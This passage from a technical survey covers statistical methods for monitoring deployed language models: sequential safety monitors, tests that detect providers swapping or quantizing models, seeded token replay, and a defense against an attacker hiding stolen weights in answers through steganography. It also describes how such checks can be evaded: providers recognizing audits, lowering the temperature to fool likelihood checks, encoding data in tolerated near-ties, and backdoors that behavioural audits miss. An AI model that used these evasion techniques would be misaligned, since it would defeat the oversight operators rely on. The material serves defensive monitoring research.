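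Stopping failed runs early also saved computation. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator preserved 86% of the model's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to do as well. A few hundred labelled runs were enough for calibration, but with only 100, the false alarm rate and power varied more.

### Comparing single thresholds with accumulated evidence

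Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm whenever one step's score crosses a fixed threshold. They tested two versions of each. The simpler monitor's threshold came from either conformal risk control or a high-probability bound. E-valuator's threshold was 1/α in the "anytime" version and calibrated in the "PAC" version. All four monitors had the same scores and calibration set.

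| Test | False alarm rate per run | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | Within target, except for the anytime version on Mistral-7B at 5% and 10% | Anytime version highest at low targets; PAC version similar to the high-probability threshold | Single thresholds earlier, after about half the solution |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm | All within target | PAC version highest | Single thresholds earlier |
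| Harmful single answers (FineHarm) | All within target | Single thresholds highest | Single thresholds earlier |

The anytime version's high power on Mistral is therefore misleading, because it raised too many false alarms at the two lowest targets. We would expect this failure from an estimated ratio with an uncorrected threshold. Mistral's low success rate may also have left too few correct solutions to estimate the ratio well. The same version stayed within its target on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

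The two papers disagree about speed. In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests on MATH, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% target, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Schirmer and colleagues found E-valuator slower than a single threshold. However, they measured delay only on the runs each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower than one that misses them. The verifiers also differed between the papers. Those in the E-valuator tests were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70, and adding up evidence helps most when no single score is convincing. Each paper also favors its own method, so an operator should compare both methods on its own traffic.

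A single threshold is the better starting point when one step can be enough to identify an unsafe run, as when an answer contains instructions for a weapon. Waiting for more evidence would only delay the alarm. A single threshold also needs less data, because it can be calibrated on safe runs alone. E-valuator also needs failed runs, and enough long runs to train the classifiers for later steps.

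Accumulating evidence across steps is better when harm builds up through steps that each look only slightly suspicious, as when someone spreads a dangerous request over many innocent-looking questions. It also helps when normal scores change during a run, because each step has its own classifier. The advantage on the multi-turn conversations fits this, but one dataset is weak evidence.

An operator can also run both monitors and divide the permitted false alarms between them. If each has a false alarm rate of at most 0.5% per run, their combined rate is at most 1%, however closely their errors are related. The single threshold can catch an obviously harmful step immediately, while the other monitor watches for a gradual pattern.

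### Deciding how many more samples to draw

A monitor can use the same tools to decide how many times to sample a model on one suspicious prompt. Separate samples from the same prompt are nearly independent, so fair bets are easier to construct for them than for the steps of a conversation.

Suppose the operator can tolerate harmful answers in at most 1% of samples and considers 10% unacceptable. A harmful answer multiplies the evidence of danger by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a harmless one by 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. For a 1% false alarm rate per prompt, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100. This happens if the first two answers are both harmful, or if three of the first 27 are.

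A second e-process can bet the other way, against the assumption that the rate is 10% or more. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 1.1 and each harmful one by 0.1. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing such a prompt, the e-process must reach 20, which takes 32 harmless answers in a row. A plan with a fixed sample size would need 29, so the option to stop early adds only three samples on a clean prompt.

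Sometimes neither e-process will reach its threshold for a long time. If the true rate is about 4%, the evidence of danger drifts neither up nor down. The operator should therefore set a maximum number of samples, such as 100, label any prompt that reaches it "undecided", and send that prompt to a human reviewer or a stronger check. Counting an undecided prompt as safe would undo the guarantee against wrongly clearing it.

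Researchers have mostly used adaptive sampling to find a model's most common answer. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling, instead of the common practice of drawing a fixed number of samples, such as 40. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes. Each sample that gives the chosen answer multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ, and each sample that gives the main rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the bet. Because the best λ depends on the unknown probabilities, *CITE* averages the evidence over several values of λ, which keeps the bet fair.

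The number of samples needed depends mainly on how close the vote is. Suppose a monitor runs a noisy judge on the same answer repeatedly to test whether the judge's majority verdict is "unsafe", and the test is allowed a 5% error rate. If the judge says "unsafe" 90% of the time, the best betting strategy typically needs about 8 samples. At 75% it needs about 23, and at 60% about 149.

When the possible answers are not known in advance, the most common one may not have appeared yet. Ota and colleagues therefore also require a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability to exceed an upper limit on any unseen answer's probability. With a 5% error rate, that upper limit is still about 24% after 20 samples. The operator also has to choose the answer, for example from a small pilot sample, before drawing the samples that test it. Otherwise, the lucky draws that put an answer ahead would also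 count as evidence for it.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit option to refuse when the sampling budget looks too small. On school mathematics problems, the method drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed plan of eight per question, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. On the harder MATH problems, 82.5% of its answers were correct, but it refused about half of the difficult questions. These results came from a version without a proven guarantee. The version with a guarantee could not certify anything within the experiment's budget of 16 samples, so an operator who wants both a strict guarantee and very few samples may have to accept many undecided cases.

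All of these rules find the model's most common answer. That answer may be wrong, and, like a majority vote, it can hide occasional harmful answers. The test of the harmful answer rate is better suited to finding those.

A conclusion about one prompt also does not extend to the model as a whole. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a preselected answer more than half the time on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The probability of that answer averaged about 43% across the problems, yet the test certified that it was above half on 24% of individual problems. Those certificates may be right for those problems, but none of them shows that the model is consistent across AIME. For a claim about the average, they found that a fixed number of samples is best spread over as many different prompts as possible,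 with one sample each.

An operator can also choose the next prompt based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor decide after each result which kind of case to label next and whether to continue. One e-process tests the claim that the system has no weak area, and another tests the claim that the auditor's search will find one. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 labelled cases. An audit can show that the system has a weak area, but a system that passes may still have one that this auditor's search did not find.

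## Testing whether the deployed model still behaves like the reference

A monitor threshold calibrated on one model may be wrong for another. If a provider changes a model without saying so, the monitor's scores can shift, and operators can no longer rely on its stated false alarm rate or on the safety tests the model passed before deployment.

Such changes do happen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but they went undetected for weeks. That year, rogue employees or faulty updates also changed the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok three times. A company that hosts someone else's model may also cut costs by quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely) or by serving a cheaper model under the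 same name.

An operator can look for a change by comparing outputs. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem: given outputs from the deployed model and from a reference model, decide whether both sets come from the same distribution. If P(y | x) is the reference model's probability of answering prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) is the deployed model's, the default assumption is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and answer y

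The reference can be a trusted copy that the operator runs, if the model is open, or outputs that the operator stored earlier, if it is closed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a provider swapping one model for another from an endpoint (one provider's service for one model) drifting while the provider considers it the same model. To protect a monitor's threshold, the operator should compare against the model used to calibrate it, even if the provider's current version is officially correct.

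### Comparing whole outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap between two sets of outputs by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel, a function that rates how similar two outputs are. Their most effective one, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The discrepancy is then

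MMD = A + B − 2C

where A is the average number of matches between two reference outputs, B the average between two deployed outputs, and C the average between one of each. Suppose A is 10, B is 12 and C is 9. The MMD is 10 + 12 − 18 = 4. If the models had the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to 0.

A permutation test shows whether the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the deployed model's outputs and the reference model's is larger than chance would produce. For each prompt, the operator pools the two models' outputs, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing has changed, the two models' outputs are exchangeable, so the real split should look like any random one. Raising an alarm only when the real MMD is in the top 5% keeps the false alarm rate at 5% per test.

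Gao and colleagues tried this on five Llama and Mistral models, with 25 prompts and an average of 10 outputs per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The changes to detect were three kinds of reduced precision and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. At a 5% false alarm rate per test, the median power was 77.4%. They set the threshold by simulating the null distribution with extra reference samples, but permutation gave the same trends. The test rarely caught a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which most users would consider harmless.

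The test is weaker when the provider returns text instead of tokens, because the operator then has to compare characters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected a 4-bit version every time and a swap for the 70B model 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, so a deployed model that passes may still have changed.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 1% false alarm rate they used, they would expect less than one false alarm in 31 tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the test could not identify the cause.

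### Using one output per prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the deployed model once and to a local reference model 100 times. They score every output with the reference model, which ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. An output's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an output made only of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score.

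Next, the operator finds where the deployed model's score falls among the m reference scores:

r = (L + U × E) / m

The rank of a deployed model's score among N reference scores is r = (L + U × E) / N, where L is the number of reference scores below it, E is the number equal to it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 73 of 100 reference scores are lower, 4 are equal and U is 0.5, then r = (73 + 0.5 × 4) / 100 = 0.75.

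If the models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test checks this over n prompts by comparing the sorted values r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)², summed over i from 1 to n

The operator raises an alarm if ω² is above the 95th percentile of its null distribution. This happens, for example, if most of the values are close to 1 because the deployed model's answers would be unusual for the reference model.

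Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with MMD, giving each test 100 outputs from the deployed model. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the answers with answers from an altered model and averaged the statistical power over that range. When the altered model had hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, the rank test averaged 86% to 90% and MMD 75% to 82%. For 4-bit versions, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% and MMD 21% to 63%. Neither test detected 8-bit versions reliably, with both averaging 16% or less.

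The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. MMD flagged one provider's copy of Mistral in every trial, apparently because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, MMD flagged the copy in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%. But the rank test requires the reference model's token probabilities, so an outside customer usually cannot use it on a closed model.

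### Prompts on which the model wavers

A tiny difference can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, as in Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test. Chauvin and colleagues therefore look for "border inputs", prompts where the top candidates for the first output token are nearly tied, so that even a slight change to the model can change which one it produces.

If two tokens lead and their logits differ by d, the first one's probability at temperature T is

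p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose an update raises d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to only 50.2%, but at 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a few samples can show the change. At the lower temperature, a prompt with one clearly most likely token would give the same token before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit for prompts whose top tokens are tied and vanishes for the others.

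To find border inputs, the operator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Rounding and benign numerical noise make many near-ties behave like ties, though exact ties should almost never occur. The operator then stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check draws only three new answers per input and measures how far each token's share has moved from the stored answers.

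One border input is not enough, because an unchanged model that chooses evenly between two tokens will give the same answer all three times in 25% of cases, which looks like a broken tie. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, if the answers are independent.

On nine open models with known alterations, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year, whereas a version of Gao and colleagues' test cost $67 and reached 0.88. Border inputs also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. If the provider returns token probabilities, tracking them costs even less, about $0.14 a year according to Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

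Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7B Mistral model to a different 14B model.

However, new hardware or software can break a tie as easily as harmful retraining can, so an alarm from this test is weak evidence that the model has become less safe. It is still a good reason to repeat the safety tests.

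### Single-token fingerprints

A few simple questions can also reveal a model's habits. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The distribution of a model's answers serves as a fingerprint, which the operator compares with a stored one.

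When the threshold was set to make the false alarm and missed detection rates equal, both were 7.3% per comparison with all 40 combinations of question and language. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both were 10.6%. Fingerprints are therefore better for detecting a full swap than for daily alarms.

These are the requirements of the four methods, with results that come from different tests and so are not directly comparable:

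| Method | Outputs from the deployed model | What the reference must supply | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with Hamming kernel | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 250 outputs | 77% median power against reduced precision and watermarks |
| Rank-based uniformity | 100, up to 30 tokens each | 100 outputs per prompt and token probabilities | 86–90% average power against hidden jailbreak instructions |
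| Border inputs | 15 single tokens | 250 single tokens | AUROC of 0.90 on small alterations |
| Single-token fingerprint | About 120 one-word answers | Stored answers to the same questions | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% missed detections |

An operator could run border inputs often and follow any alarm with a test on longer answers, because short probes give little evidence of how the model handles a dangerous request.

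### Why exact equality is often the wrong standard

Two correct deployments of the same model can differ slightly because of hardware, precision or default settings. With enough samples, a test of exact equality will flag even a tiny difference. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful from 5.0% to 5.2%. With 10,000 answers from each model, a test at the 5% significance level would raise an alarm only about 10% of the time. With a million from each, it would almost always raise one.

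Tests with few samples can also fail a model that hasn't changed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests per audit, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048. The test separated 16 current models well. But when a service added an instruction, such as one to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits even though it was the same model.

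One remedy is to list the acceptable configurations and raise an alarm only if the outputs fit none of them. Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. It first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. The alarm threshold is the highest count that any acceptable configuration would ordinarily produce.

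On 26 apparently honest commercial endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit of 200 requests. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. A long list of acceptable configurations can also hide real changes. With thresholds set on the same list, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its short answers. *API-TAIL* detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

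An operator should therefore list only configurations that it has tested for safety. If it accepted any system prompt, for example, it would also accept one with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules.

### Allowing a change up to ε

Another remedy is to compare the behavior that matters instead of the exact text. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each answer a score between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example, and test whether the distribution of scores has moved by more than a tolerance ε:

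D(baseline scores, current scores) ≤ ε

A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance D is the largest difference between the two models' average values of φ that any network of the chosen kind can produce.

The audit is an e-process, so the auditor can check the evidence after every batch. It sends each prompt to both models, which get scores b and b′, and multiplies the evidence by

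S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

If the true distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the bet is fair. The auditor trains φ only on earlier prompts to avoid choosing a bet after seeing its result. To limit the false alarm rate to 5% over the whole audit, the auditor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

A larger tolerance ε makes evidence accumulate more slowly. If φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.15 on one prompt, the evidence grows by 14.6% when ε is 0.0038, but by only 6.6% when ε is 0.076.

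Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and tested models they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. With up to 2,000 samples, the audit detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. When they compared each unchanged model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, though they ran only 24 repetitions per model.

To choose a tolerance, they measured the distance caused by a change that an auditor might accept:

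| Change used to measure ε | Behavior | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Different sampling settings for Llama 3 8B | Toxicity | 0.0038 |
| Worked examples added to Llama 3 8B's prompt | Translation quality | 0.0072 |
| A version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse less | Toxicity | 0.076 |

The last value was the highest that Richter and colleagues tried, and it can be too generous a tolerance because it would allow a change as large as the one that made the model refuse less. With ε at 0.0038, the audit consistently flagged five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as translation and writing code. All five had become more toxic. As ε approached a model's true distance from the baseline, the detection rate fell towards zero.

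At two settings of ε where the false alarm rate should have been at most 5%, the audit raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs. A true rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. The tolerance is also an estimate, and an error in it could cause extra alarms.

In the translation test, the audit compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, and detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples. An operator protecting a safety monitor could use the monitor's score as the behavior to test. The operator could then choose ε by making a harmless change, such as moving to new hardware, and checking that the monitor's false alarm and missed detection rates are still acceptable.

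This audit needs a reliable score for the behavior, which is hard to build for deception or deliberate underperformance. Richter and colleagues warn that the audit is not designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a rare trigger. The test prompts would probably never include the trigger, so the two sets of scores would look the same.

### Testing every day

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the model never changes. To average only one a year, the operator has to lower the rate to about 0.27% per test, which reduces the test's power unless the operator collects more samples.

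Repeating the test after an alarm also reduces false alarms. If both tests have to raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the expected number falls to about 0.9 a year (365 × 0.05²). But if the operator compares every day's outputs with the same stored reference sample, an unusual sample can cause false alarms day after day, so the confirming test should use fresh reference outputs where possible.

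An e-process can limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a whole month of daily checks. An operator who starts a new e-process each month would expect at most 0.6 false alarms a year (12 × 0.05). Restarting also limits how much a long quiet period can delay an alarm.

### When the provider recognizes the test

A dishonest provider could send suspected test queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper or altered one. The test would then pass no matter how many samples the operator drew. Border inputs are easy to recognize because they are odd fragments that arrive repeatedly. The MMD test also repeats each prompt about ten times.

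To reduce the risk that a provider recognizes an audit, Zhu and colleagues take prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and send each one only once. They did not test whether a provider could still spot the audit, for instance by noticing a pattern across prompts. Bruckner suggests rewording simple questions for each audit, but has not shown that the fingerprint stays the same when the wording changes. Miao and colleagues list the detection of audits by providers as an unsolved problem.

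An operator with its own users can do better by applying the rank test and *API-TAIL* to a random sample of answers that those users have already received. This is possible because both need only one answer per prompt. A provider can't treat these queries differently without treating real users differently. The operator still needs the reference model's weights and permission to use the conversations.

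Partial substitution can be hard to detect even with natural queries. If the provider replaces 5% of answers at random, only about ten of 200 answers will come from the substitute. In that case, *API-TAIL*'s power ranged from zero to 96%, depending mostly on how much the substitute differed from the claimed model.

### Why a passing test does not clear a single output

Distribution tests compare sets of outputs, so they can't show whether a single output was tampered with. If the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, receiving that answer once from the deployed model is no evidence of tampering. An attacker could also replace a single answer with another that the model might plausibly have given, and no one could detect the change from the text.

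Rare tampering, like other rare behavior, will usually be missing from the sample. Even if the sample includes one changed answer, that answer is unlikely to affect the result.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to distribution tests, that many different outputs are statistically consistent with the reference, which leaves room for manipulation. To check a particular answer, the operator needs seeded replay to determine which tokens the model should have drawn on that run.

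## Replaying an output with the same seed

An operator who knows the seed can sample each token on a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers. This removes nearly all the sampling randomness, so two correct runs can differ only because of small, benign numerical noise from rounding, hardware and batching.

### Scoring each token against the seed

Karvonen and colleagues score each token with a method they call Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It builds on the Gumbel-max trick described earlier, which the popular serving program vLLM uses. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 from the seeded generator and converts it into Gumbel noise:

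gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

It multiplies this noise by the temperature T and adds it to the token's logit zᵢ:

sᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The token with the highest total sᵢ becomes the next token.

To check a token that a provider sent, the operator recomputes the totals on the trusted copy with the same seed. The margin is the amount by which the provider's token falls short of the winner:

margin = s(winning token) − s(provider's token)

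If the provider sent the winning token, the margin is 0. This example uses the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Gumbel noise | Total | Margin if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 0.02 |
| C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.80 |

The trusted copy draws A. If the provider sent B, a small rounding difference could explain the mismatch, because A and B are nearly tied. If the provider sent C, the provider's logits would have to differ from the trusted copy's by a total of 1.80, which rounding rarely causes. Without the seed, C would not look suspicious, because the model draws it about 9% of the time.

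Serving software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling. If the trusted copy discarded the provider's token, the margin is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the margin so that one token cannot dominate the average.

### Checking a whole answer in one pass

The operator should not simply regenerate the answer and compare the two texts. *LLM-42* reports that two runs mostly produce the same next token while their text so far is identical, but diverge after the first mismatch. One harmless near-tie between two tokens could therefore make the rest of a correct answer look wrong.

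The operator gives the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's answer, then scores each token given the recorded text before it. The model can process all positions in parallel, so checking an answer is faster than writing it. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. The operator then averages the margins over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. The operator sets this threshold using runs known to be correct.

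### How many tokens a reliable verdict needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 prompts and up to about a million tokens per configuration. Five configurations were correct but used different hardware or software, and four had a deliberate fault.

In most of the correct configurations, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. But match rates are high even in faulty configurations, because many tokens are so likely that almost any random numbers would select them. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, depending on the model, and with the weights quantized to 4 bits, 92% to 93% matched. A score that only counts matches therefore detects faults less well than one that also accounts for the size of the mismatches.

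On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. The table below converts the paper's results into average power over thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1% per batch:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 22% | 4% | under 1% |
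| 100 | over 99% | 59% | 8% | under 1% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | under 1% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | under 1% |

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Storing them in 8 bits changes the output only slightly, so most tokens still match and the evidence builds up slowly. The batches mixed tokens from many answers. Tokens within one answer may be less independent, so 300 consecutive tokens from one answer could give weaker evidence than the table suggests.

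How easily replay can detect a change to a single answer depends on how much of the answer was changed. If an attacker replaced the whole answer, the margins should be at least as bad as with the wrong seed, and 100 tokens would probably be enough to detect it. A single changed word is much harder to catch. When Llama 3.1 8B ran correctly on the same hardware and software as the trusted copy, about 4 in 10,000 tokens still had an infinite margin, because they were just inside the software's cutoff on one run and just outside it on the other. If tokens were independent, an operator who raised an alarm at any infinite margin would flag about 18% of unaltered 500-token answers.

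### How mixed hardware hides small faults

The null distribution is wider when it includes several kinds of hardware or software. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with a trusted copy that ran vLLM on one H200 graphics processor:

| Provider's configuration | Tokens that match | Margin exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, same hardware and software | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Correct, four H200s | 98% | 0.10 |
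| Correct, one older A100 | 97% | 0.61 |
| Correct, Hugging Face software | 95% | 2.26 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 4.27 |

By this measure, the correct model on an A100 diverged more than a model with an 8-bit cache, and the correct model on Hugging Face software diverged more than one with 4-bit weights. An operator who accepts all these correct configurations has to set the threshold high enough for the noisiest one, so small faults in the others will pass.

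When the provider's configuration matched the trusted copy's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature of 1.1. After Karvonen and colleagues added the A100 and multi-processor runs to the null distribution, the average margin could no longer detect that temperature. Adding the Hugging Face runs also made the 8-bit cache hard to detect, though 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still clearly detectable. The two smaller models varied much less between configurations.

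The best solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each combination of hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for repeatable inference, recommends a separate group of checking machines for each type of graphics processor. If this is impractical, Karvonen and colleagues suggest making one small change that the operator would accept, such as an 8-bit cache, and flagging anything that diverges more than this change does.

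Using a different score can also recover some of the lost power. In one test, a simulated bug made the software ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose at random between the two most likely tokens. The average margin did not detect this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the mixed hardware, but a score that kept only the largest 0.01% of margins detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. An operator can compute several scores from the same replay, but has to divide the permitted false alarms among them.

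### Why matching the average likelihood does not fool the check

A simpler check needs no seed. The operator computes how unlikely the trusted copy considers each token and takes the average, called the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the trusted copy gives to each token the provider sent. Using 4-bit weights raised this average from 0.50 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B, because the altered model more often produced tokens to which the correct model gives a low probability.

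A dishonest provider can hide its use of a 4-bit model from a cross-entropy check by lowering the temperature, which favors likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.89, the 4-bit model's cross-entropy fell to 0.46, below the correct model's, and the check did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still worked, because the 4-bit model's average margin rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, compared with nearly 0 for the correct model. Many different texts have the same average likelihood, but a known seed leaves only one or a few acceptable tokens at each position. Changing the temperature also changes how much Gumbel noise goes into each total, which causes more mismatches.

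Cross-entropy is still useful when the operator cannot get the seed, although it needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantization. It also detected the temperature of 1.1 on mixed hardware, which the average margin missed.

### What the operator needs for a replay

To replay an output, the operator needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so only the company that owns the model can replay its outputs. The company can use replay to monitor its own servers.

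The sampling procedure can also make a replay diverge. Rinberg and colleagues point out that some programs skip the random draw when only one token survives the cutoff. If the trusted copy draws a random number anyway, the two random number generators will be out of sync from then on. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The operator could replay this if the server recorded how it chose each token, but neither group has tested it.

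The operator needs no seed at temperature zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-zero outputs to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the standard 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

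Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without replaying it, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take several weeks.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Tokens are a coarse signal, since a faulty model often samples the right one. A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its logits, change even when the token does not. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies the thousands of activations at a token by a random matrix to get a short list of, say, eight numbers. The operator does the same on the trusted copy with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two lists. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations usually shows up as a large distance between the lists.

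With this method, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUROC of 0.9997 from only two tokens. They needed about 16 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache reliably, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR. The provider does not have to share its sampling seed, but it must change its software and send extra data with each answer.

Fingerprints cannot show that the model chose the text. A provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model and send genuine fingerprints. This would save no money, since the provider would still have to run the correct model, but it would work for someone who wants to change what users read. An operator worried about tampering therefore needs the token check as well.

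### Hiding data in the tolerated variation

Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a company's inference server and wants to steal the model's weights. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects them. In the three-token example, sending A could stand for 0 and sending B for 1. Both tokens would pass a check that allows for rounding.

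In this defense, a separate server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and model version. An isolated checking server then replays a secret random sample of these answers. If it finds tokens that the correct model was very unlikely to produce with the logged seed, the security team investigates.

The checking server decides which tokens to tolerate by estimating each token's fixed-seed likelihood, the probability that a correct server using the known seed would choose that token, given numerical noise. Suppose the noise in each token's total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the example, B's total then exceeds A's about 39% of the time, and C's is almost never the highest. With a threshold of 1%, the server would accept A and B but flag C.

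The threshold also limits how much an attacker can hide. If the server accepts only one token at a position, the attacker has no choice and can send no information there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and four allow two. For a whole answer,

hidden bits ≤ Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ|

where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens the server would accept at position t. Suppose that in a 500-token answer, one position in ten has two acceptable tokens and the others have one. This averages 0.1 bits per token, so the answer can hide at most 50 bits, or about six characters of text. An attacker who could choose any token would have about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in the same answer.

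The bound holds however cleverly the attacker encodes the data, as long as every token passes the check. It is most useful for protecting something large. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so at 50 bits per answer the attacker would need 160 billion answers. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit into three answers. If the attacker could steal an encrypted backup of the weights some other way, this defense would do little to protect the key.

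### How much the defense reduced leakage

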